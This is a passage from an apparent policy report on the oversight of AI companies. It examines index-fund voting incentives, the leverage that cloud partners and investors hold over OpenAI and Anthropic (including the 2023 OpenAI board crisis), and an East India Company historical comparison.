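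Competition between fund managers explains why they bother with oversight at all, but it is a less convincing reason for them to oversee any one company. If BlackRock improves Amazon, every rival fund that owns Amazon benefits too, so BlackRock gains little advantage. Competition therefore mostly encourages managers to promote standards that they can apply to thousands of companies with little effort, such as yearly elections for directors, rather than to scrutinize a single AI laboratory closely.

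### Do owners of the whole market want caution?

Another reply to Bebchuk and Hirst is that the funds' investors own a little of almost everything, so if one company profits by damaging others, they lose money on their shares in the others. The legal scholar Madison Condon made this argument about carbon emissions in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020).

Index funds own shares both in AI companies and in companies that AI could harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company would gain $50 billion by releasing a model that criminals could easily use for hacking, and that the attacks would cost other listed companies $80 billion. An investor who owned shares only in the AI company would want the release. Index funds that held 8% of every listed company would gain $4 billion from the release but lose $6.4 billion from the attacks, so their investors should want the company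 to wait.

Index fund investors also have little reason to care which company wins a race. If Alphabet takes $20 billion of business from Microsoft by launching first, the funds gain on one holding roughly what they lose on the other. But if rushing caused an accident, the investors would still bear their share of the damage. This is a decent argument that they should favour more caution than a founder whose wealth is in one company, at least when a disaster would hurt the whole economy.

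When an AI company harms others, index funds have a financial reason to object only if the harm reduces the value of their other investments. If an AI system replaces clerks in many companies, the wages the clerks lose become profits for companies in the same portfolio, and the funds may gain. If a government uses a company's AI to watch its citizens, the harm to them doesn't affect the funds' returns unless it costs some listed company money.

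The funds also own companies that profit from the AI race whoever wins. Nvidia sells chips to the competitors, while Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent out data centres. A general slowdown would hurt all four, which are among the largest companies in the index. Whether the funds' investors would gain from a slowdown depends on how likely a serious accident is, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

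Asking rival AI companies to slow down together could also be legally dangerous for the managers. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the three managers, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. The managers denied it, but a similar request to AI companies would invite the same accusation.

The incentive problem remains even when caution would clearly benefit the funds' investors. In the hacking example, preventing the release would save them $2.4 billion but earn the manager only $1.2 million a year.

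Climate is the usual example of harm that spreads across a portfolio, but the managers' votes on it give little support to the common-owner argument. In 2025, Vanguard backed none of the 71 climate proposals it voted on, BlackRock backed 3.0% and State Street backed 8.2%, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Divergent Mandates* (2026).

Fortune (2023) reported that between the 2020–21 and 2022–23 voting seasons, support for environmental and social proposals fell from 41.3% to 8.7% at BlackRock, from 29.6% to 3% at Vanguard and from 43.7% to 21.2% at State Street. Their funds owned the whole market throughout, so common ownership can't explain the change. Political attacks on such voting and more demanding proposals probably explain some of it.

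### The ExxonMobil contest

The most successful challenge that index funds have supported was at the oil company ExxonMobil. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund with about 0.02% of the shares, proposed four candidates for the board. It argued that Exxon had earned poor returns and had no serious plan for a world that burned less oil. Exxon lost $22 billion that year. At the annual meeting in May 2021, BlackRock voted for three of the four candidates, Vanguard and State Street voted for two each, and three candidates won seats.

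The three managers held about a fifth of Exxon's shares, and Engine No. 1 could hardly have won without their votes. But the hedge fund started the contest, found the candidates and paid for the campaign, so the managers only had to choose between two sets of directors. This fits Bebchuk and Hirst's argument, because voting costs a manager very little.

The challenge took less than six months, which is quick for replacing directors against a company's wishes, but it had a limited effect on Exxon's business. Exxon adopted a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but in October 2023 it agreed to buy another oil producer, Pioneer, for about $60 billion.

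A similar contest could succeed at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, but the challenger would probably have to show that carelessness with AI was losing shareholders money. Exxon's critics could point to years of bad returns, whereas AI has made these companies' investors a great deal of money. Index managers also backed few challengers in 2025. Semafor reports that Vanguard voted for 8.6% of the candidates running against a company's own nominees, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%.

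### Votes on AI in 2025 and 2026

Amazon's best-supported AI proposal of 2026, on data centres and climate targets, won 18.4% of the vote. The three managers almost certainly did not cast all their votes for it, because they hold about that percentage of Amazon's shares and a larger percentage of the votes cast, since some shareholders do not vote. The same is probably true of 2025, when the result was slightly higher.

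Other results in 2026 show more clearly how the funds voted. A proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon won 0.001% of the vote, by Glass Lewis's figures, so none of the three can have given it significant support. At Alphabet, the audit committee proposal won 3.7% and Vanguard's funds had about 4% of the votes cast, so they cannot all have voted for it.

Shareholder proposals in general win far more support than AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which average 7.6%. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports average support of 27.9% for all shareholder proposals in 2026, and 42% for those on disclosing political spending. Founders' votes explain part of the gap, but large asset managers are also unusually likely to side with boards. In 2025 the ten largest did so more often than 40 other American firms, according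 to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026).

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, was more willing to oppose a board over AI. In June 2026 it backed a proposal that Alphabet report on how gaps in its oversight could let governments use its cloud and AI services for surveillance, censorship or targeting. The proposal cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Its supporters wanted to know whether Google can see what a government does with its technology, and whether it would step in if it found misuse (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*).

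More than 40 investors had campaigned for the report. Together they managed $1.15 trillion but directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company. Norway's support brought the proposal attention that these investors could not have won alone, but Alphabet's founders had enough votes to defeat it.

The Norwegian fund invests across the world's stock markets, much as an index fund does, but the Norwegian state owns it and keeps the returns. If the fund held 1% of a company that became $10 billion more valuable, Norway would gain $100 million, whereas the commercial manager in the earlier example would earn $0.4 million a year. Unlike an ordinary index fund, the Norwegian fund can also sell shares on ethical grounds, although this is hard to do with a huge technology company. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions during a review,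 after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund out of the largest technology companies.

### Limits on talks and new voters

American law requires anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the holding. Investors who do not seek to influence control of the company may file a short form, Schedule 13G. Others must file the longer Schedule 13D and update it quickly when their plans change, which would be a heavy burden for a manager with thousands of holdings.

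In February 2025 the SEC's staff narrowed what an investor can do while using the short form. A manager can still explain its views and how they affect its votes, but it may lose the short form if it pressures executives to make a specific change, for instance by saying it will oppose a director unless the company adopts its recommendation. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance. State Street has less than 5% of each company in the table, so the guidance does not limit it at those companies unless it acts as a group with other investors.

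The guidance weakens deterrence, because a board is more likely to avoid a penalty if it knows what would trigger one. Fund managers can still vote against a director whose company was reckless with AI, but they now have to be careful about warning the board beforehand. Alliance Advisors, which helps companies win shareholder votes, finds that investors have become more guarded in meetings and vaguer in their published voting policies.

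The managers' votes are also becoming less unified. All three have split the teams that oversee companies, so funds under one manager may vote differently. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes a wider breakup of the voting blocs that companies used to rely on.

Some funds now let their investors direct the votes, usually by choosing from a short list of voting policies. Randall reports that by June 2026 more than 900 funds offered this, up from about 400 a year earlier, and more than 400,000 people had enrolled. They are still a tiny fraction of the people who own index funds.

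These investors receive nearly all the gains from a better-run company, so their incentive isn't limited to a small fee, as the manager's is. But each has little money at stake. Someone whose fund holds $2,000 of Alphabet shares would gain less than $5 if the company, worth about $4.4 trillion in June, became $10 billion more valuable. Few people will study AI safety for that, although some may vote for caution as citizens who would have to live with the results. If many more enrol, both companies and challengers such as Engine No. 1 will find it harder to win a vote by persuading three managers.

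## Investors and cloud suppliers with power over AI companies

Index fund managers have votes at AI companies but earn very little by using them well. The cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google cannot choose the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic, but they have a great deal of other power. They rent out the computing power that large AI models need, have invested billions of dollars in one or both companies, and sell the companies' models to their own customers.

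### What partners can do

| Source of power | When a partner can use it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Staged funding | The AI company misses a target or asks for its next payment | At the next payment, often months away |
| Computing supply | A contract ends, the AI company breaks it, or it needs more capacity | Usually months; years for capacity still to be built |
| Consent rights | The AI company wants to make a decision that the contract covers | Before the decision takes effect |
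| Access to models | At any time while the licence lasts | At once |
| Exclusivity | The AI company makes a deal with a rival partner | Weeks or months, through talks or a lawsuit |
| Hiring staff | Employees lose confidence in the company's leaders | Days |

Staged funding can be very effective when the AI company is short of money. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company by the end of the year, and OpenAI restructured in October.

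A cloud company could switch off a customer's machines in minutes, but its contract will normally forbid this unless the customer has broken the terms. Refusing extra capacity is easier, and an AI company that cannot get enough computing power falls behind its rivals.

Consent rights are a check in Grant and Keohane's sense, because they apply before a decision takes effect. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, so Microsoft could bargain over the terms for months.

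The best public evidence on such rights comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. In January 2024 it ordered the companies in three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, to hand over information. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the AI developer, and that at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Cloud companies used these rights to different degrees. The published version conceals which company had which right, so outsiders cannot use it to work out which company could have objected to which decisions.

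The FTC's staff also found that, depending on the terms, cloud companies could get information that ordinary shareholders never see, including model performance, customer usage and the developer's future computing needs. Some partners could place engineers inside each other's companies. In terms of the deterrence condition, such a partner is unusually likely to discover an abuse.

The FTC staff worried mainly about competition, because contracts and technical barriers make it expensive for a developer to change suppliers, and a cloud company might use what it learns to build rival models. When the FTC released the report, its chair, Lina Khan, warned that the partnerships could "create lock-in". Two commissioners dissented in part. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, emphasised the technology's promise for growth and productivity.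 He took over as chair three days later. The staff took no view on whether anyone had broken the law and did not examine whether partners make AI companies safer.

### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The board could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

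On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as board chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before everyone else. Brockman resigned that evening.

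Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the company's second interim chief executive in three days. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for the new group, and that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

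Late on 21 November, less than five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Microsoft then received a non-voting board seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

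There was little doubt that OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors could have stood by their decision, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no staff.

Microsoft made the OpenAI employees' threat to leave believable. Researchers who leave an AI laboratory usually lose access to its computing power and models, but Microsoft had data centres and a licence to OpenAI's technology. It also had money that OpenAI still needed. Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as computing power.

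OpenAI's employees had their own reasons to revolt, so Altman's return doesn't show that Microsoft overruled the board. Those reasons included loyalty to Altman and the directors' failure to explain themselves. The crisis also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors won some concessions. Altman accepted the outside review, and he and Brockman returned without their board seats, though Altman regained his in March. The board might have held out if it had prepared its evidence and published more of it.

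Formal control of OpenAI turned out to be of little use without the cooperation of its staff and its main supplier, Microsoft. Microsoft used its power within three days, far faster than any election, legislative inquiry or shareholder vote. But it did so to help an executive whom the board had just tried to hold to account, before anyone outside the board could judge whether the directors were right.

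### OpenAI after its restructuring

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Those percentages have since fallen. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. New shares on those terms would reduce Microsoft's 27% to about 23% and the foundation's 26% to about 22%, not counting any shares that either of them bought. OpenAI has made no public stock market filing that would let outsiders calculate the exact current figures.

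Special rights let the foundation appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors, regardless of the size of its stake. Its safety committee can order the company to halt a model's release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, secured commitments on these powers before they let the restructuring proceed. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. These formal powers are strong, but the two boards initially had nearly the same members, and a foundation that dismissed a popular chief executive could face a revolt like the one in 2023.

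OpenAI and Microsoft also changed their contract, then changed it again on 27 April 2026:

| Subject | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Excluded AGI, which OpenAI's board could declare | Runs to 2032 and includes models built after AGI | Still runs to 2032, but is no longer exclusive |
| Sale of models to software developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud or OpenAI itself | The same until independent experts confirm AGI | Through any cloud |
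| Computing supply | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal; OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Microsoft's services | Microsoft remains the main cloud partner |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until experts confirm AGI | A share until 2030, up to a fixed total |

The original AGI clause let OpenAI's board deny Microsoft the technology by declaring that AGI had arrived. The board lost that power in 2025.

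Microsoft lost its exclusivity after OpenAI turned to Amazon, which committed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion. Quartz (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Microsoft had considered suing both companies because a related cloud deal might infringe its rights. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract about two months after Amazon's commitment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up exclusivity and, in return, no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products.

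OpenAI now has several large suppliers, so each has less power over it than Microsoft had in 2023. This makes it harder for any one partner to bully OpenAI, but it also limits a partner's ability to stop the company.

### Anthropic's suppliers and their shares

Anthropic also has several partners, and its stock market filings describe their terms in much more detail. Amazon holds non-voting shares, plus notes that would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6% if it converted them all (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). A contractual limit on Amazon's ownership currently prevents full conversion, but Amazon can waive it. According to Anthropic, shares that Amazon or Google sells to an unrelated buyer generally become voting shares. The buyer would then have votes that the seller never had, although the founders' special share would still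 outvote the buyer.

Seven suppliers bought more non-voting shares alongside the November 2026 offering. Anthropic (2026) lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid the public price of $83 a share, about $26.0 billion in total. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). AMD paid $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, so the other three together paid roughly $2.5 billion.

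The table shows what else the main partners provide. Most of the terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and the funding figures for Google and AMD reflect the November purchases.

| Partner | What Anthropic buys | Funding still conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion of services by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion, tied partly to revenue targets |
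| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps as computing capacity arrives |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | None disclosed |
| AMD | Chips | Up to $2.5 billion as it delivers and installs chips |
| Broadcom | Leased computing equipment | Up to $42 billion in notes that pay the rent |

None of the published conditions concerns safety. Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic's revenue is too low, and Amazon's funding becomes available as Anthropic's computing capacity grows. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic had blacked out the exact revenue targets, so outsiders cannot tell how much pressure they create. Broadcom's notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate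 would cost an extra $400 million a year.

The offering made staged funding a much weaker threat to Anthropic. The conditional money from Google, Amazon and AMD comes to $27.5 billion, while Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and Mowshowitz had counted $131 billion on hand in October. Zinner points out that Google's and AMD's purchases also gave Anthropic $12.5 billion in cash that it would otherwise have had to meet conditions to get. But the company has roughly $900 billion of commitments over the coming years, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, so the conditions could matter again if its revenue disappointed.

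Anthropic has little freedom to leave its computing contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It must pay each supplier a minimum amount even if it uses less, and it can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft never delivers.

The contracts with SpaceX are much easier to end. Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, whose AI models compete with Anthropic's, could therefore take away a large amount of Anthropic's computing power by the middle of 2027.

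Anthropic also sells to many of its customers through cloud companies. Lichtenberg reports that these companies' online marketplaces accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's sales between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices on those marketplaces and could quickly promote a competing model.

Zinner adds a fair caution, that the existence of these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

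### Would partners use this power to prevent abuse?

There is a decent case for treating investors and cloud suppliers as overseers of AI companies. Unlike legislators and most fund managers, they have engineers who can understand a model's test results, and some have a contractual right to information. They can act within days or months. They also have reputations to protect, because a dangerous model sold through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud would embarrass that company too.

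Microsoft and OpenAI once had a formal joint board that reviewed the safety of new models before release. But Microsoft, which was supposed to help with this oversight, tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it, as the company confirmed to *The New York Times* in 2024.

Partners also have a strong financial interest in releasing models quickly. Suppose that Amazon forced Anthropic to delay a model and the delay reduced Anthropic's value by a hypothetical 10%. At the offering's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Amazon's 14.6% stake would lose roughly $22 billion, and Amazon would also lose cloud fees. The delay would benefit Amazon financially only if it expected to lose even more from releasing the model. A partner might well step in over fraud or the theft of a model, which would damage its investment. Like other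 shareholders, it has much less reason to object if the AI company gains at the expense of outsiders.

Nobody elects the partners either. If Amazon cut off an AI company, whatever its reasons, the people affected could not vote on the decision or demand an explanation. If Alphabet did so, its outside shareholders could not even replace the directors responsible. On the evidence so far, partners are better placed than anyone else to stop an AI company quickly, but their contracts mostly reward it for growing. In the one major crisis, the partner helped restore the chief executive.

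### How partners depend on AI companies

A partner that punishes an AI company may also hurt itself badly. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing power, though some of the amounts are upper limits. OpenAI accounts for $730 billion of the total and Anthropic for $672 billion. Oracle, a cloud company, has about $300 billion of these contracts, all from OpenAI, so it would find it very hard to cut OpenAI off over a safety dispute.

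Amazon and Google also have a lot to lose as shareholders. Lichtenberg estimates that the two companies' paper gains on Anthropic were roughly $260 billion at the offering price. Amazon reported $62.9 billion in gains on its stakes in private companies between January and September 2026, most of it from Anthropic.

Partners get back some of the money they invest as payment for cloud services, which the FTC's staff called "circular spending". This may limit a partner's losses if the investment fails, but the partner still has to build the data centres. SOC Investment Group, which wants Amazon to report what its AI spending earns, puts Amazon's capital spending at around $220 billion in 2026. Over the latest twelve months, Amazon's operations brought in $42 billion less than it spent on property and equipment. If Anthropic stopped growing, Amazon could have expensive data centres without enough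 customers.

SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year in rent if it cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. Unlike Oracle, it trains its own frontier models and could use the chips itself, so it has more freedom to cancel. If it did, it would most likely be to beat Anthropic rather than to object to how Anthropic uses its models.

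## Shareholders and Parliament in the control of the East India Company

Shareholders and Parliament had to control the East India Company, a private company with its own army, territory and taxes. English merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. From the 1750s it conquered much of India, and it governed there until 1858. Shareholders in London elected its directors and could overrule them, and Parliament could rewrite the charter that gave the Company its monopoly of British trade with Asia.

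Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) argues that the Company had behaved like a government since the seventeenth century, when it taxed and judged the people of its coastal settlements. After 1765 it taxed tens of millions of people, and both its shareholders and Parliament wanted some of the money.

### The shareholders' court

The shareholders met in the General Court, which *The ‘Little Parliament’* (Bowen, 1991) calls the Company's ultimate sovereign body. Before 1773, anyone with at least £500 of stock had one vote, however much they held. The £500 was face value, so when the stock traded at £165 per £100 in April 1766, a vote cost £825. Women could hold stock and vote, though they could not vote for Parliament. Each year the shareholders chose 24 directors, who had to own £2,000 of stock each. They also voted on the dividend.

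Rich shareholders got round the limit of one vote each by transferring stock in £500 blocks to friends, who voted as instructed and then gave it back. Robins (2012) describes in *The Corporation That Changed the World* how Robert Clive used this method against the Company's chairman, Laurence Sulivan. Clive had led the Company's troops to victory at Plassey in Bengal in 1757, and Bengal's new ruler had rewarded him with about £30,000 a year from land that the Company held. Sulivan wanted to stop the payments. For the election of March 1763, Clive created more than 220 votes and Sulivan about 160.

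Sulivan narrowly won and stopped the payments to Clive. A year later the shareholders removed him as chairman, restored Clive's income for ten years and sent Clive back to govern Bengal. The shareholders could remove a chairman quickly, but they used this power to reward the official he had tried to restrain.

An Act of 1767 required shareholders to hold their stock for six months before voting. This stopped last-minute splitting, but shareholders could still split their stock earlier, and Robins reports that there was more splitting for the election of April 1769 than for any previous one.

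The General Court has a bad reputation, partly because the Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay described its meetings as riotous and corrupt. Bowen points out that other observers often praised its order and its speeches, and that newspapers reported its debates in full. The Court could also uncover wrongdoing, at least when fraud threatened the shareholders' own money. In 1772 a few well-informed shareholders kept asking questions until they exposed a group of directors who had been speculating in the Company's stock. The scandal ruined the chairman, Sir George Colebrooke.

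### Dividends and famine

In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, the nominal ruler of much of India, gave the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. By Robins's figures, annual collections rose from £606,000 the year before to £2.5 million two years later. Clive wrote home urging his agents to buy Company stock. They bought £30,000 of it for him, starting before news of the grant reached London in April 1766.

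Other investors wanted the money at once. In September 1766 the General Court raised the dividend from 6% to 10% against the directors' wishes. In May 1767, after debating from noon until four the next morning, it voted for 12.5%. On roughly £3.2 million of stock, the two votes would have raised the annual cost of the dividend from about £192,000 to £400,000.

The government had war debts to pay and also wanted a share of the Company's Indian profits. William Pitt the Elder, then prime minister, preferred taxing those profits to taxing the American colonies, according to *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2019). Parliament capped the dividend at 10% and required the Company to pay the government £400,000 a year. In 1769 it let the dividend rise towards 12.5% as long as the payments continued. Neither deal set rules for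 how the Company should govern Bengal.

In 1769 the rains failed in Bengal, and by 1770 people were starving. Estimates of the deaths range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Company officials bought up rice and sold it at famine prices, while the Company kept collecting taxes and increased them. It spent 90,000 rupees on relief, about 0.5% of a year's revenue.

The shareholders voted for dividends of 11% in December 1769, 12% in September 1770 and 12.5% in March 1771. The first reports of famine reached London only in December 1770, so the shareholders did not know about it at the first two votes, but the press was describing it by the third.

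### The state loan and the Regulating Act

In March 1772 the East India Company's shareholders voted themselves another dividend of 12.5%. Three months later, a London banker's disappearance set off a credit crisis across Europe, and the Company had to postpone its September auction of Asian goods. It owed more than £1.5 million on bills that its officials in India had drawn on London, nearly £1 million in taxes and £300,000 to the Bank of England. By August the directors were secretly telling the government that they needed at least £1 million.

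In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and capped the dividend at 6% until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year changed how the Company worked:

- The stake needed for a vote rose to £1,000. A holding of £3,000 gave two votes, £6,000 three and £10,000 four.
- Directors served for four years, and shareholders elected a quarter of them each year.
- A governor-general and four councillors, all named in the Act, took charge in Bengal.
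- The Crown set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta, partly to protect Indians from British subjects.
- The directors had to show ministers the letters from India about government, war and revenue.

Lord North, the prime minister, hoped that fewer and richer voters would behave better. Robins reports that 1,246 of the 2,153 shareholders, or 58%, lost their votes. Bowen counts 2,826 stock accounts that March, and the difference may be accounts already too small to carry a vote. Shareholders still had some reason to split their stock under the new scale, since £10,000 gave four votes in one name but ten in ten names.

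The politician Edmund Burke argued in a parliamentary report of June 1783, reprinted in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke*, that the changes had made the General Court worse. Small shareholders had at least brought some public opinion into it. Officials who had grown rich in India could easily afford the largest stakes, so the men most likely to have abused their power gained the most votes over any inquiry into that abuse. Shareholders also could not be relied on to protect the Company's long-term value, because an abuse often raised revenue at first and did its damage later.

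The new council in Bengal also had a serious flaw, because it was led by the man it was supposed to investigate. Parliament sent three councillors from Britain to investigate corruption, but made Warren Hastings, who already governed Bengal for the Company, governor-general with a casting vote. The newcomers outvoted Hastings and his one ally three to two until one of them died in 1776. Hastings's casting vote then gave him control of the council.

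### The vote to keep Warren Hastings

The directors first tried to recall Hastings in 1776, after reports of disputes in his council, but the shareholders overruled them. Hastings's agent in London then offered his resignation, and the directors accepted it. When the news reached Calcutta in 1777, Hastings denied that he had resigned, and the Supreme Court there ruled in his favour.

The House of Commons was next to try to remove Hastings. By 1782 the Company was fighting the Marathas, a confederacy in western and central India, and Mysore in the south. Henry Dundas, a Scottish politician, had led an inquiry into the wars, and in May the Commons passed his resolution that Hastings had acted against the nation's honour and policy and that the directors should remove him. The directors agreed in October, but a group of shareholders demanded a ballot of the General Court, which the Company held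 on 31 October.

The shareholders voted 428 to 75 to ask the directors to rescind Hastings's recall. The motion, printed in the Gazette, the government's official newspaper, gave three reasons: the directors' own letters had encouraged the Maratha war, peace was near, and it would be dangerous to weaken the government of Bengal at such a moment.

These arguments had some merit. The latest dispatch from Bengal was dated 8 April, and no one voting in London knew that Hastings's envoy had signed a peace treaty with the Marathas on 17 May. But the ballot was secret, so nobody could tell how many of the 428 votes came from people who owed a job, a contract or a fortune to Hastings.

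The Commons could not dismiss Hastings because its resolution was not a law. Burke explained that, under an Act of 1780, a governor-general could be removed only if the directors and the king's ministers both agreed. The shareholders could reverse the directors' decision, so they had in effect a veto over Parliament's wishes. Hastings stayed in India until February 1785, more than two and a half years after the Commons had condemned him.

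### Fox's bill and Pitt's Act

In November 1783 Charles James Fox, a leading minister in a new coalition government, introduced a bill to replace the East India Company's directors with seven commissioners appointed by Parliament. Shareholders would have kept their stock but lost control of the Company. Fox argued that the charter was a trust, which Parliament could take back if the Company abused it. The Company replied that the bill was an attack on its property and would give Fox's allies a huge number of well-paid jobs to hand out. The second objection was reasonable, because whoever controlled appointments in India could use them to win a lot of support at home.

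The bill passed the Commons easily. King George III, who hated Fox, let peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it in December, and the king dismissed the government. William Pitt the Younger became prime minister and won a large majority in the election of 1784. Fox's party blamed its defeat on money from men who had made fortunes in India, although Fox's alliance with North, his old opponent, had also been unpopular.

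Pitt's India Act of August 1784 left the directors in place and put a government Board of Control above them. The Board could direct the Company's civil and military affairs in India, and the shareholders could not revoke a directors' order that the Board had approved. The Crown could also recall any of the Company's officials in India on its own authority, so a shareholder vote like that of 1782 could no longer keep a governor-general in office.

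Robins thinks the Company accepted this because Pitt let the directors keep making appointments and helped protect the dividend. Pitt cut the tax on tea from 119% to 12.5%, which took business from smugglers and raised the Company's tea imports from 5 million to 13 million pounds in weight within a year. He also let the Company borrow to keep paying its 8% dividend, so the shareholders kept their income even though they had given up their most important political power.

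### The impeachment

The Crown could now recall officials, but Parliament had no good way to punish them for what they had already done. In 1773 a Commons committee had concluded that Clive acquired his fortune in Bengal illegally. Clive's friends in the Commons weakened the motion against him, and the House then praised his "great and meritorious" services. In Madras, officials arrested their governor, George Pigot, and were only fined £1,000 after he died in their custody in 1777.

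Burke tried impeachment, in which the Commons brings charges and the Lords decides them. The charges against Hastings included extorting money from Indian rulers, taking presents and awarding corrupt contracts. The trial ran from February 1788 to April 1795, but the Lords sat for only 149 days of it. They acquitted him on every charge.

Burke's speeches were magnificent, but the charges were badly drafted and covered far too much. Hastings could also argue that he had saved British India in wartime, a defence that would have carried less weight in an ordinary criminal court. Robins considers the charge over an opium contract unanswerable. In 1781 Hastings gave the contract on generous terms to Stephen Sulivan, whose father, Laurence, was the Company's chairman and Hastings's patron. Stephen quickly sold it for £40,000. P. J. Marshall, in his 1965 study of the impeachment, also takes the charges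 more seriously than Hastings's admirers had.

The trial cost Hastings a fortune, but the Company then gave him a pension of £4,000 a year and lent him £50,000 without interest. The chance of a ruinous trial gave other officials some reason to avoid corruption, but they could also reasonably expect an acquittal and help from the Company.

### Why the shareholders and Parliament acted as they did

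Shareholders' desire for dividends explains the votes of 1766 to 1771 well, but not the 1782 vote on Hastings. Under a deal of 1781, the state took three-quarters of any surplus left after an 8% dividend, so shareholders had less to gain from extra revenue. Patronage explains that vote better. Burke wrote that an owner of the Company's stock would always be "in the first instance, a politician", because stock brought influence over thousands of jobs and contracts. Adam Smith similarly said that investors bought a share in appointing the plunderers of India.

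The membership of the General Court also changed. *Investment and Empire in the Later Eighteenth Century* (Bowen, 1989) finds that events in Bengal in the 1760s reshaped the ownership of Company stock, and examines the role of speculation and political manipulation. *The East India Company in Eighteenth-Century Politics* (Sutherland, 1952) shows that ministers built up their own supporters among the directors and shareholders. Parliament was therefore not wholly separate from the Company it oversaw. When a government was weak, as in 1782, its supporters in the Company could not secure the votes it needed.

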